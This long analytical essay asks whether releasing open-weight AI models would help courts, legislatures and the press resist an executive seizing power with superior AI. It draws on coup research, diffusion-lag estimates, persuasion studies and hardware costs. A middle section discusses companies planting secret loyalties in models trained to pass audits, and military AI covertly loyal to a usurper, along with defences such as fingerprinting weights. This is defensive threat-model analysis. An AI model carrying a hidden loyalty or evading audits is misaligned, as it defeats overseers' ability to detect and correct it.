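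*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) examined what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups succeeded more often when the plotters captured the leader, and capture appeared less likely when the regime already had a presidential guard.

Counterbalancing has serious drawbacks. It did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Armed counterweights also made a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which became a civil war.

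### From soldiers to software

De Bruin notes limits to these findings. She studied traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, and left out self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers beyond those the law allows. That excludes Yoon's declaration of martial law and much of what people fear from an executive with superior AI. The forces in her data also worked for the ruler, whereas an oversight committee with its own AI would be there to check the executive.

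The reason counterbalancing works applies only partly to giving defenders AI. A second armed force helps because its members want to resist. AI would let a court read and draft faster, but it wouldn't give the judges a new reason to rule against the government. If they already want to but lack staff, the extra capacity could be decisive.

Her work gives firmer support to the idea that a counterweight has to be independent. A guard unit under the army's command would not protect against the army. Likewise, a court would gain little from AI that the executive could switch off. The risk of civil war probably carries over least to AI counterweights, because giving a newspaper a good model does not give it an armed force.

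In De Bruin's data, plotters who faced counterweights were less likely to succeed but tried no less often. This also casts doubt on Forethought's suggestion that leaders might only consider seizing power if they see a clear opportunity, so prepositioned safeguards could prevent some attempts from starting. A head of state with a comfortable position to lose may be more cautious than an aggrieved colonel, but it would be unwise to count on that, so institutions with their own AI should expect to have to use it.

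### Would open preparation start a scramble for power?

80,000 Hours says that efforts to prevent power concentration could set off a scramble. If everyone believes that everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some people may try to seize it first. De Bruin's result on new forces is the closest thing to historical evidence for this. Officers who resent a rival force, or expect it to grow stronger, have a reason to act early. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also assumes that dictators who divide their forces run a significant risk of military retaliation, and cites recent work suggesting that timing is essential.

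De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out the reverse explanation, that leaders who already face a high risk of a coup are more likely to create new forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's review. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services increased the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. If resentment drives the attempts, a research system for a legislative committee should provoke less of it than a rival army would.

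A counterweight can be worth having even if it provokes coup attempts. Historically, nearly half of coup attempts have succeeded. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of an attempt each year and half succeed, so the yearly chance of a successful coup is 2%. A new counterweight doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year only, and permanently cuts the success rate to 40%. The chance of a successful coup is then 3.2% in the first year and 1.6% in each later year. By the end of the fourth year, the lower risk in later years has offset the higher risk in the first, and after that the country is safer overall. These numbers are invented, and four years is a long time when AI is changing quickly. Failed attempts also do damage. After the 2016 coup failed in Turkey, President Erdoğan purged the army and public service, arrested political opponents and shut down media organisations.

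Relying on later diffusion also gives a power-seeker a reason to hurry. Someone with an exclusive model can read the same lag estimates as everyone else and knows that the advantage will shrink when the next good open model comes out. An announced programme adds a definite date, such as the day a legislature's new system starts work, and the most dangerous time is between the announcement and that date. Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist with a coup. Acting that early would remove most of the danger, because nobody would yet have a model worth rushing to use.

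80,000 Hours also recommends less adversarial language. Hadshar followed this advice when she changed the subject of her profile from AI-enabled coups to extreme power concentration, partly because the original framing seemed more likely to turn political. Institutions could also avoid adversarial framing. A court that buys AI to clear its backlog gives a president less reason to move early than one that announces a defence against him, and its clerks would still get much of the same practice using AI.

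## The case for waiting: what trailing open models can still do

Supporters of later diffusion can argue that the lag has benefits, and isn't only a harm that institutions might survive. Some people who have thought hard about open models favor a delay because it lets others see what a new model can do before everyone has a copy.

### A delay that people can use

The AI researcher Richard Ngo would ideally have open models trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could assess big risks and prepare for them before anyone could use models that capable. He starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source and thinks open models are key to progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. But he worries that new weapons will eventually outpace defences, because people can harden infrastructure but human bodies stay about as vulnerable as they are now.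 If open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require a waiting period before anyone released the weights, during which defenders could work with the model, perhaps through the developer's servers. He would fix its length in advance, because red tape and special interests could otherwise prolong it.

When Ngo wrote, he considered a lag of one to two years the status quo. Open models now trail by four to ten months, measured from public release, so his condition for imposing a waiting period has arguably been met.

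In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months, and he expects the lead to last. He argues that if closed models turned out to be safe and open ones dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. Alexander calls himself neutral on open models. He doubts that they can last in the long run, but would rather wait for a first small disaster to settle the matter than spend political capital on a ban now.

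His argument is about AI systems that might turn against people in general, and it is weaker when the danger is a person. Six months of warning help only if whoever has the better model is willing to give it. A president or chief executive who was planning a power grab would use those months to get ready. The argument still holds if several independent organisations have frontier models and only one of those organisations is the danger, because the others can raise the alarm and help courts and newspapers prepare.

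Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, develops the idea furthest in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. During this time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences against it. She offers this as an alternative to nonproliferation, which would try to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. She thinks nonproliferation would fail because the cost of matching a given level of performance drops so fast. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank like this, inspectors would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains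 traces of uranium.

Toner's suggestions for using the buffer include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive software with the best models before attackers have equally good ones, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Much of this needs no AI. She sees two ways to get more time. Developers can delay wide availability for a limited period, as they largely do already, or researchers can predict dangerous capabilities sooner.

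A legislature could also use the time to buy machines, train its staff on older models and settle how members would meet if a president tried to stop them. If it learns about a capability on the day of a model's public release, it has the four to ten months of the catch-up lag to prepare before an open model matches it and anyone can use it. It would have roughly eight to fourteen months if the developer disclosed the capability when its own staff started using the model.

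But Toner restricts her argument to what she calls fixed-capability targets, which are policies aimed at a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. She says it doesn't apply to frontier targets, which concern the best systems at any given time. A power grab that depends on exclusive access is mostly a frontier problem, because the usurper benefits from having a better model than everyone else, however good the other models are. Toner also doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years.

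### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model that explains how a capability can spread to everyone without the leader losing its advantage. A developer invests *i* dollars in the computation used for training. Hardware prices determine how many operations that buys, and the quality of the training methods determines how well the resulting model performs:

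*performance = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *f_h* converts dollars into operations and *f_a* converts operations into performance. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, the same investment yields a better model each year.

This has two consequences. First, any given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Second, every developer, including the richest, gets more performance for the money it already spends. Because of this performance effect, followers can keep improving without catching up.

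The paper follows three developers with different budgets as they approach a "Capability X". At the start, nobody can afford to train a model that has it. After one round of improvements, the largest investor can. A company with a moderate budget can after a second round, and an individual can after a third. By then the two bigger developers have moved well beyond X and may have found a new capability that the individual can't reach.

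A court doesn't train models, so on its own it would get Capability X even later than the individual. But when a company with a moderate budget publishes its model's weights, the court gets the capability at the same time as that company. Pilz and colleagues recognise this shortcut but recommend caution, because publishing weights spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. They want society to build defences during what they call the critical period, between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors.

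The model also gives a rough estimate of the lag. Suppose the cost of matching a given AI system falls tenfold every two years. That is about what happened with GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020 and which the company Mosaic claimed to match for a tenth of the price two years later. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget then trails by two years, and one with a hundredth trails by four. If the leader doubles its spending every two years while the follower's stays flat, the lag grows by about seven months every two years.

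Real followers have done much better than this calculation implies. Moonshot's eleven-fold disadvantage in computation should have put Kimi K2.5 a little over two years behind GPT-5, but the gap was less than six months. One reason may be that training methods are improving faster now than in 2020. Another is probably that followers learn from leaders by reading what they publish, hiring their staff or training on their models' outputs. The simple version of the model leaves this out because it assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves.

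This weakens the case for relying on later diffusion to counter a secret model, because followers can't distil the model and its developer has strong reasons not to publish how it works. Open developers might then need closer to the two years that the difference in budgets implies.

Pilz and colleagues also consider when being ahead is useful. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so owning the best digit reader gives almost no advantage. But in zero-sum competition, all the value comes from beating an opponent, and a tiny lead can bring large rewards. Their examples are financial trading, entertainment and law, "in which the aim is to defeat an opponent's argument in court".

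Institutions that check power have some tasks that need only a good enough model, and others where they have to outdo an opponent. A court looking for a date in a file needs a model that can find dates, but a newspaper suing the government to release that file needs better arguments than the government's.

### Work that an older model can finish

Some jobs have a fixed standard, so success doesn't depend on how good anyone else's model is. Installing a published patch for a known software flaw closes that flaw to every attacker. An auditor who finds that a budget's totals don't match has found a real discrepancy, even if a much better model prepared the budget. Toner's point about falling costs applies to these defenders too, since reading a large archive also gets cheap quickly after someone first manages to do it.

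A defender can often make up for a weaker model by using it more. Suppose the best closed model finds 98% of the relevant pages in an archive and an open model finds 90%. If the open model reads everything twice and its mistakes on each reading are independent, it misses only 1% of the relevant pages, compared with 2% for one reading by the closed model. An oversight committee could search two million pages of ordinary correspondence this way. The search would take longer, but the committee would not have to wait for the next open release.

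The calculation fails if somebody used a better model to disguise the important pages, because the open model's mistakes are then no longer independent. Wording that fooled it once will probably fool it again. Finding money that an official forgot to record is a fixed-standard problem, but if a stronger model has split the money into hundreds of plausible payments, the auditor is competing with that model.

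The opponent may also control how much work defenders have to do. Pilz and colleagues point out that even near a performance ceiling, large investors keep an advantage because they can run more copies of a model. An executive that could send a committee two million pages could send 200 million instead. Each page would be no harder to read, but the committee might not have enough computers to read them all before a vote.

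Formal verification shows how far a fixed standard can protect a defender. An engineer specifies what a program must never do, and someone then proves mathematically that the program never does it. A separate program, called a proof checker, checks every step. These proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of them, including bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of generated inputs. This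 testing finds only the crashes that those inputs happen to trigger, while a proof covers every permitted input. Even an attacker with a much stronger model could not use a permitted input to crash the part of the program that the proof covers.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 ways into the software, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, a type that few office servers use. The proofs show that a program will finish normally without crashing or misusing memory, but not that it gives the right answers. An attacker could also look for a way in through other software, or trick a clerk into handing over a password.

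Within those limits, a weak model can do no harm by writing a bad proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A weaker model would fail more often and might never finish, but it could not give a court false confidence in a broken proof. The court would not need a capable model to check the result either, since the checker is a small program that is itself verified. Kleppmann expects the difficult part to become writing the specification, which states what to prove. This step matters because a proof of the wrong property protects nobody.

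The project is weaker evidence that open models could have done this work. Claude is a closed model, and open models do worst on tasks their developers haven't seen. If they are eight to ten months behind at writing proofs, they would reach Claude's October 2026 level in the summer of 2027. The delay may not matter much for widely used software, because one organisation with a frontier model can publish proofs that protect every user. Such an organisation is less likely to do this for a court's own case-management system.

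### Contests with a better model

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that political contests could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI, but their persuasion experiments support a somewhat different conclusion.

In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

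The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

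An open model that is eight months old can also write 300 words almost instantly. The systems in these experiments ranged from ChatGPT-4o, from 2024, to GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so they were not all at the frontier. The experiments compared AI with humans and did not compare strong models with weak ones. They are therefore much clearer evidence for giving an opposition party some capable AI than for giving it the best available.

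Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give another reason to doubt that a better model would decide such contests. They tested whether a company could quietly change its users' opinions. They built a chatbot that ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 and the closed model Claude Sonnet 5. After letting people get used to it for four weeks, they assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

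Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, though a broader three-question measure showed a small effect. A single conversation with open persuasion moved support by 21 points.

The hidden campaign failed mainly because the chatbot had so few chances to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject partly because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money, yet after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. A stronger model might have argued better, but it would have had the same trouble getting people to talk about basic income.

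A power grab could remove that obstacle. On the night a president declares martial law, millions of people may ask a chatbot whether the declaration is legal and what they should do. They would be starting the political conversation themselves, which is closer to the open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. Whoever ran the most popular chatbot would have a large advantage, even with an ordinary model. A newspaper with an equally persuasive open model would still need people to come to it for answers.

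Model quality probably matters more in live hacking, because attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws, and whichever side finds one first can use it or close it. Toner discusses the hope that defenders could use a GPT-6-level model against GPT-5-level attacks, and thinks this might work to some extent in some cases. But if the executive has exclusive access to the newer model, the court has to defend itself with the older one. The gap can be large. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models.

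Political strategy is harder to judge. Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that he expected AI to become good at it later than at coding or mathematics. A developer can check automatically whether a program runs, but the results of a political plan depend on how society reacts, and existing training gives models little direct practice at political strategy. Developers might build special training for it. Until they do, an executive's lead in strategy may be smaller than its lead in hacking, which would leave an opposition party with an older model at less of a disadvantage.

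### Finding a loyalty that a better model hid

The most worrying of these contests is the auditor's search for a secret loyalty. Forethought doesn't assume that hiding a loyalty is easier than finding one, and it expects detection methods to improve too. But auditors would have weaker AI than the company, and they may also get too little access to the model's internals or training data, which better AI would not fix. An auditor with a frontier model and no training data might do worse than one with an older model and all the company's records.

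Davidson described how a company could train a model to pass the company's own tests, which it knows in detail. The model might also pass unfamiliar tests from outside auditors, because those would be less sophisticated. Forethought thinks the problem would be worst if there were only one leading project, because that project would know far more than anyone else about planting and finding secret loyalties. Its internal audits would also be unreliable, since the AI systems conducting them might be secretly loyal too. If several projects are about equally capable, their systems can monitor each other.

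Time can also help the auditor. Davidson pointed out that if a company trained a secretly loyal model and the weights still existed five years later, someone might invent a new test and discover what the company had done. The company can't know what tests people will have by then. Davidson thinks that for most of a period of rapid AI progress, a chief executive who asked for advice on such a scheme might hear that there was a real risk of getting caught.

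Suppose a company plants a loyalty in January, and a year later open models match the model it used. If an independent body has kept a copy of the weights, auditors can then examine them on equal terms, and their position improves with every later open release. The company may have moved on to a new version with a better-hidden loyalty, but proof that it had corrupted the old one would give the armed forces good reason to stop using the new one. This only works if somebody keeps the old weights and the company has not yet used its systems to seize power. Davidson expects that a company with something to hide would lock the weights away to prevent unwelcome tests.

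Institutions can make some of this easier by turning contests into checks against a fixed standard. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and storing it in several safe places. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights, and any change to the weights produces a different one. An inspector with a cheap laptop and no AI can compare the fingerprint of the model running in a ministry with the stored one, and if they don't match, somebody has changed the model. The method can't reveal a loyalty that the developer planted during training, so auditors still have to do the hardest part of their job, but they have to examine each version only once.

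Proofs about software work in a similar way, since they guarantee that some flaws don't exist, so defenders don't have to race to find them. This sort of preparation is the best use of a delay because its results hold up against later models. A legislature that spends the same months only learning to use last year's chatbot will benefit less from that work once the executive gets a new one.

### Systems that outsiders cannot enter

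Some of a usurper's advantages don't depend on model quality. Filan suggested to Davidson that opponents willing to break the law might replace a president's loyal AI with their own. Davidson was not convinced, since outsiders can't install software on the government's robots. Their AI also couldn't issue a permit, release a prisoner or stop a payment on behalf of an automated agency, whether it was a frontier model or one that was a year old.

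Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a usurper if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. An outside model might help a newspaper identify the loyal systems, but it could not order the others to intervene.

Davidson made an exception for organisations in which people still do the work with the help of AI. An official who receives a strange order can ask a different model whether it is lawful, and can refuse to carry it out. He thought that in the armed forces, the people who buy and set up the software would be better placed to change it than the officers who make decisions in real time. Those employees could use an open model even if it was some way behind the frontier. Many unlawful orders are not subtle, and an older model with knowledge of the constitution could flag an instruction to close the legislature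 as unlawful.

For this purpose, the deadline is the day machines replace the officials. Suppose a ministry plans to automate the last of its payment offices in December. If an open model reaches the staff in April, they have eight months to use it to check orders and refuse unlawful ones. A frontier model that arrives the following January would be too late, even if it is better in every respect, because the payment offices would have no staff to use it.

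## Releasing near-frontier weights now

The simplest way to give defenders capable AI in advance is for a developer to publish the weights of a model at or near the frontier. Once people have downloaded copies, neither the developer nor a government can take them back, change them or watch how people use them. Nobody has to decide in advance who deserves access, so this helps groups that would never get onto an official list and some that don't exist yet, such as a party founded after a rigged election.

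When a company keeps the weights, access can end within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later and cited the ban as evidence that people can't rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. When closed American tools refused to analyse the code from the attack on Hugging Face, investigators used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions.

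But an open model that trails the frontier by eight months has all these advantages too. They are good reasons to prefer open weights to access through a company's servers, but they don't show that anyone needs to release weights early. Whether early release is needed depends on how much defenders would gain from having the weights eight months sooner.

### Howard's argument

The argument in this form goes back to *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee has to let people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT,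 and not the model itself.

People inside the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models faster than anyone outside. Howard thought this gap would become unsustainable if AI became extremely powerful. Anyone who wanted power would try to train a model, steal one, or get a job at a company or government department that controlled access. The groups that succeeded "could become more powerful than any state". He preferred to give everyone the full model because he thought most people would use it to create and protect.

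Howard applied this only to a world where AI becomes a very big deal. If progress stopped short of that, he thought ordinary liability for misuse would be enough. He also wrote that there was time to learn before legislating, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, which now looks far too low. Faster progress makes his worry about the gap more urgent, but leaves less time to learn how society copes with powerful open models.

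Ben Brooks took up the argument two years later in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He thought American developers were converging on releasing open models that lagged behind the frontier and keeping their best models closed. OpenAI, for example, had released an open model two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Brooks wanted frontier models to be open by default too, and restricted only where there was good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. He accepted that developers might have to get outside evaluations before release.

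His main fear was "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their AI from a handful of companies. That is mostly a worry about economic dependence, but his criticism of closed providers applies directly to power grabs. He calls their assurances of privacy and access "parchment guarantees" because they hold only as long as the provider keeps its word. A court that runs a model on its own machines doesn't depend on a provider for either.

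### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the open letter of July 2026 followed the debut of Kimi K3. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed on Friday 24 July. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend.

Most of the letter is about business. Its signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, make developers and cloud companies compete, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask Washington to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. The letter does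 not mention a coup or any other seizure of power.

The letter also doesn't commit any signatory to publishing its own best model, so someone who favoured later diffusion could comfortably have signed it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but reserve their most capable systems for services they control. The letter even recommends keeping frontier-scale models for frontier problems and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else.

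More competition would not necessarily make a power grab harder. Suppose five American companies compete to sell equally good closed models at falling prices. One government could still order all five to cut off a newspaper on the same afternoon. If a single dominant company published its weights, the market might be much less competitive, but the newspaper could keep using its copy of the model. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, also doubted that openness would reliably produce competition. They pointed out that Android is open source, but Google keeps significant control over its development and the mobile market is still concentrated.

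Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips for China, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

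Amodei wrote more about power than the signatories did. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret for its army and security services. He is right that publishing other models wouldn't stop anyone from training a secret one. But he doesn't consider whether people living under that government could resist better if they had good open models.

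Both sides have money at stake. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley suggested that Anthropic had held back because open weights compete with its business, while Nvidia, which led the letter, sells the chips people need to run open models.

### How quickly a released model falls behind

A downloaded model stays as capable as it was at release, while the frontier advances. On Epoch's capabilities index, the top score among public models rose from 147 in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, to 174 in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, or about 1.4 points a month. The table below shows how far a model that matched the best public model at release would fall behind if progress continues at this rate. The last column assumes that a power-seeker has an unreleased model four months ahead of the public frontier.

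| Time since release | Points behind the best public model | Points behind the unreleased model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release day | 0 | 6 |
| 6 months | 8 | 14 |
| 12 months | 17 | 22 |
| 24 months | 34 | 39 |

After two years, the gap is larger than the one between o3 and Fable 5.2. If progress were 50% faster, the figures in the middle column would be 13 points after 6 months, 25 after 12 months and 50 after 24 months.

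After a frontier model's weights were published, other developers would keep releasing open models. With a catch-up lag of four to ten months, one of these would match the published model within that time, and an institution such as a court would then do better to switch. So publishing the weights of one frontier model, once, gives institutions only a four-to-ten-month lead over where they would otherwise have been.

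Lasting protection would require a leading developer to commit to publishing the weights of every new model on the day of its public launch. This would remove the catch-up lag but leave the internal lead. If the internal lead is four months and preparation takes three, institutions would have an equal model working after seven months, compared with 11 to 17 if they waited for open models to catch up. In the earlier example, where a president fills the constitutional court with loyalists in month six, the judges would still be a month too late. They could be ready after five months if they had practised on earlier models and cut their preparation to one month. Neither date would be soon enough for a sudden coup.

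### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Model weights are of little use without a machine that can run them. Kimi K3 is a good test case because it was very near the frontier at release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second, behind Claude Fable 5, on a test of office work.

The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. The actual files total 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model use 16 bits per parameter and the compressed parts need extra numbers to set their scale, according to AMD (2026). Only about 104 billion parameters are active for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. But the active set changes from one token to the next, so the machine needs to keep all the parameters in fast memory. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes could hold about 2% of the model.

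vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model on popular open software, gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum and recommends more than one server for real traffic. AMD, which sells rival chips, fitted the model onto a single server with eight of its own and checked it on 1,319 maths problems, but made no claims about speed. For efficient use, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips.

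Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips cost up to $3.4 million there, five to six times as much as in the United States. A server with eight chips, which is enough to run Kimi K3 for a modest number of people, would therefore cost roughly $570,000 to $680,000 in the United States. At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $5 million, plus electricity, networking and staff.

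Defenders could rent chips instead of buying them. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running the model on 32 older Nvidia chips for a total of $64 an hour. At that rate, running it around the clock would cost about $560,000 a year, and running it eight hours a day on 250 working days would cost $128,000. But this was the price for spare capacity, which Hyperstack can take back when it needs the machines, so defenders could lose access during a political crisis. The company's logs also show that the system had room for only about 140,000 tokens at once, or around 100,000 words, shared among all users.

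Paying a host by the token is much cheaper. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read. If a page has 500 tokens, an oversight committee could have two million pages read for about $3,000, plus the cost of the answers. The committee would again depend on someone else's servers, but less than it would with a closed model, because anyone can host Kimi K3. If one company cut the committee off, the committee could switch to another, perhaps in a different country. Fable 5's customers could not do that. Confidential court files are harder to move between hosts.

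So a supreme court or a large national newspaper could afford to run Kimi K3 on its own server, but a local paper almost certainly couldn't. A regional newsroom might use a grant to buy a desktop machine like the one Leong (2026) describes in *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000*, but even two of them would have slightly too little memory for Kimi K3. A single machine could run a smaller model, such as the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which needs about 190 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. On one test of using software tools, that model beat the four other open models it was compared with and came close to Claude Sonnet 5.

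Smaller models probably fall further behind on work that requires a lot of knowledge. When *JFinBench* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on questions from Japanese financial certification exams, larger models generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between score and number of parameters. There were exceptions, and the sample was small. On a legal research test listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, Kimi K3 scored 44.2, Fable 5 scored 49.5, and GLM-5.2, a smaller open model, scored 31.3. A court that could run only the smaller model would lose much of the benefit of near-frontier weights.

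A court would also need at least one engineer to look after the system, preferably hired before the emergency, because clerks can't be expected to fix its problems. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and that its answers can become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it.

### Using a model without building the next one

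In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander explains why he and others objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to share its work openly. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms, so anyone with a copy could be their own frontier lab. In fact, progress depends on enormous amounts of computation. People with the weights can use a model but can't improve on it, which Alexander finds less frightening. But this also means that institutions that check power still depend on whoever trains the next model.

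Alexander's claim is slightly too strong, because further training can improve an existing model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by continuing to train K3 without adding parameters, and gained 3.5 points on *JFinBench*. A university could do something similar on a smaller scale, for example by training a model on its country's case law. But Moonshot had its own researchers and computers. And as Slater and Masiello observe, anyone who builds on a released model is still constrained by the choices its developer made during the original training.

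Howard hoped that volunteers could get around this. He pointed out in 2023 that gaming machines had more computing capacity than the world was using for AI, and suggested that their owners could train open models together. This would be hard at today's scale, since it would take about 50 gaming cards just to hold Kimi K3 in memory. The open models closest to the frontier come from companies, not volunteers.

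Critics of the case for openness also point out that releasing weights doesn't redistribute computing power. Suppose a ministry runs Kimi K3 on a thousand servers and a court runs it on one. A search that takes the ministry an hour will take the court about six weeks. The industry letter's request for public computing power covers startups and researchers but doesn't mention courts or newspapers. Several newspapers could share a server, or a legislature could set aside machines for its committees. Without something like this, early release helps mainly with tasks that need only one copy of the model, such as checking whether one emergency order is lawful.

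### Depending on Chinese developers

*Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), named Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models so far. Both are Chinese, so institutions elsewhere that want the best open model depend on foreign companies that have no obligation to them.

These companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. US export controls limit their supply of chips, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve everyone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that others have built, while still earning money from its own service. This incentive would weaken if Moonshot got enough chips to serve its customers itself. The company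 did not price Kimi K3 as a cheap substitute for American models, so it may come to see outside hosts as competitors.

A model's origin could also affect whether an institution can trust it. James Landay, the Stanford institute's director, calls open weights "open distribution", because users can run a model without knowing what data went into it or why it behaves as it does. He says that merely replacing closed American labs with Chinese ones that publish weights would mean the "same concentration of power, different flag". He also worries that a model might send data back to its maker, which a court can prevent by keeping the machine off the internet. Isolation wouldn't reveal whether the developer had trained the model to give slanted answers about certain governments, but the court could check for this by comparing its answers with those of a model from another country. One candidate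 is A.X K2, which *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as part of the Korean government's sovereign AI project, though Korean judges might prefer a different model for a case against their own executive.

American institutions might also lose the legal right to use Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on their use by American companies, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions in response to the distillation accusations against Moonshot. Neither measure could erase the copies that people had already downloaded, but a newspaper's lawyers would probably tell it to stop using them, and a court would be reluctant to use them illegally. A president who wanted to weaken the press and the courts could present a ban as an ordinary security measure against China. A ban on a near-frontier open model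 from an American developer would be harder to justify.

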